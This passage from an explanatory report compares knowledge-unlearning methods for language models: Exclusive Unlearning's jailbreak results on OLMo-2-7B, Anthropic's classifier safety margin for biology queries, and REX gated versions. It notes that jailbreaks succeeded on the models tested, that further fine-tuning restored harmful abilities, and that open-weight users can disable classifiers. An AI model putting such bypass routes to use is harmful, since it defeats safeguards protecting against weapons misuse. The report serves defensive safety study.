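Researchers already treat over-removal as less serious than under-removal, though not always where this is justified. Hsu and colleagues alter the forgotten images slightly and divide the unlearned model's chance of classifying them correctly by the retrained model's. A ratio of 1 is a match, and they call values below 1 "more tolerable" than values above it. But they study the deletion of personal data, where a ratio far below 1 can reveal whose images were in the training set. The same preference is much easier to defend for weapons knowledge. Evaluators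 can publish residue and overshoot separately so that readers can apply their own weights.

### Exclusive Unlearning, the deliberate extreme

*Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) lists only what a model should keep, such as medicine, rather than what it should forget, and removes everything else.

The model first generates varied text, which serves as a sample of its knowledge. Training then pushes its predictions on this text towards a uniform distribution, in which every token in the vocabulary is equally likely, while ordinary training on medical instructions preserves the chosen skill. When a question produces a nearly uniform distribution, the system returns a fixed refusal instead of gibberish.

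The table gives results for OLMo-2-7B. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and the first row shows how often they produced a harmful answer on one of two test sets:

| Measure | Original | Ordinary unlearning on harmful examples | Exclusive Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks | 29.2% | 42.1% | 0.3% |
| Medical multiple-choice questions | 50.6% | 46.3% | 47.5% |
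| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 71.3% | – | 0.4% |
| MMLU | 44.2% | – | 23.1% |

The defence against jailbreaks is excellent, and the model kept most of its medical knowledge. A judge rated its written medical answers about as highly as the original model's. Outside medicine, it lost nearly all its arithmetic ability, and its MMLU score fell to chance. Sasaki and colleagues recommend the method only for specialized models, where such losses matter less, though a hospital might still need an assistant that can do arithmetic.

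Even this much over-removal did not erase the harmful abilities. After a little further training on ordinary instructions, the attack success rate rose to about 40 percent. Sasaki and colleagues conclude that the model had suppressed these abilities rather than lost them, so they advise against training such a model further.

The method may also protect least against the greatest biological risks. Sasaki and colleagues found that some general questions survived removal because their representations lay close to medicine, while the harmful questions in their tests lay far from it. A question about a dangerous pathogen could well lie close to medicine too, but they did not test hazardous biology separately.

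### How much benign loss a developer accepts

Anthropic has described a safety margin of this kind in its own product, although it blocks requests with separate classifiers rather than removing knowledge from the weights. It launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users, because misuse could be catastrophic. Requests the classifiers caught went to a less capable model, including many in what Anthropic calls a "safety margin" of questions that were very likely harmless.

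In August 2026 the company narrowed the margin, which cut these diversions by about 85 percent in its tests. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so the model was still not usable for professional biology research. In its statement, the company gives no numerical limit on how many harmless requests it is willing to block. But as in the worked example, a smaller margin was enough once the classifiers got better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

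A safety margin in a model's weights is harder to correct than one in a classifier. Anthropic could adjust its boundary within weeks, and it also runs a programme that gives verified life scientists more permissive safeguards. A developer who has released a model's weights can't do either, and can't rely on classifiers because users can switch them off.

REX reduces the harm from overshoot in the public version, because the developer can keep the version with the extra experts for approved researchers. A vaccine researcher who needs the missing knowledge can apply to use that version. On Qwen3.5, it scored 80.8 percent on hazardous biology, while the public version scored 32.4 percent.
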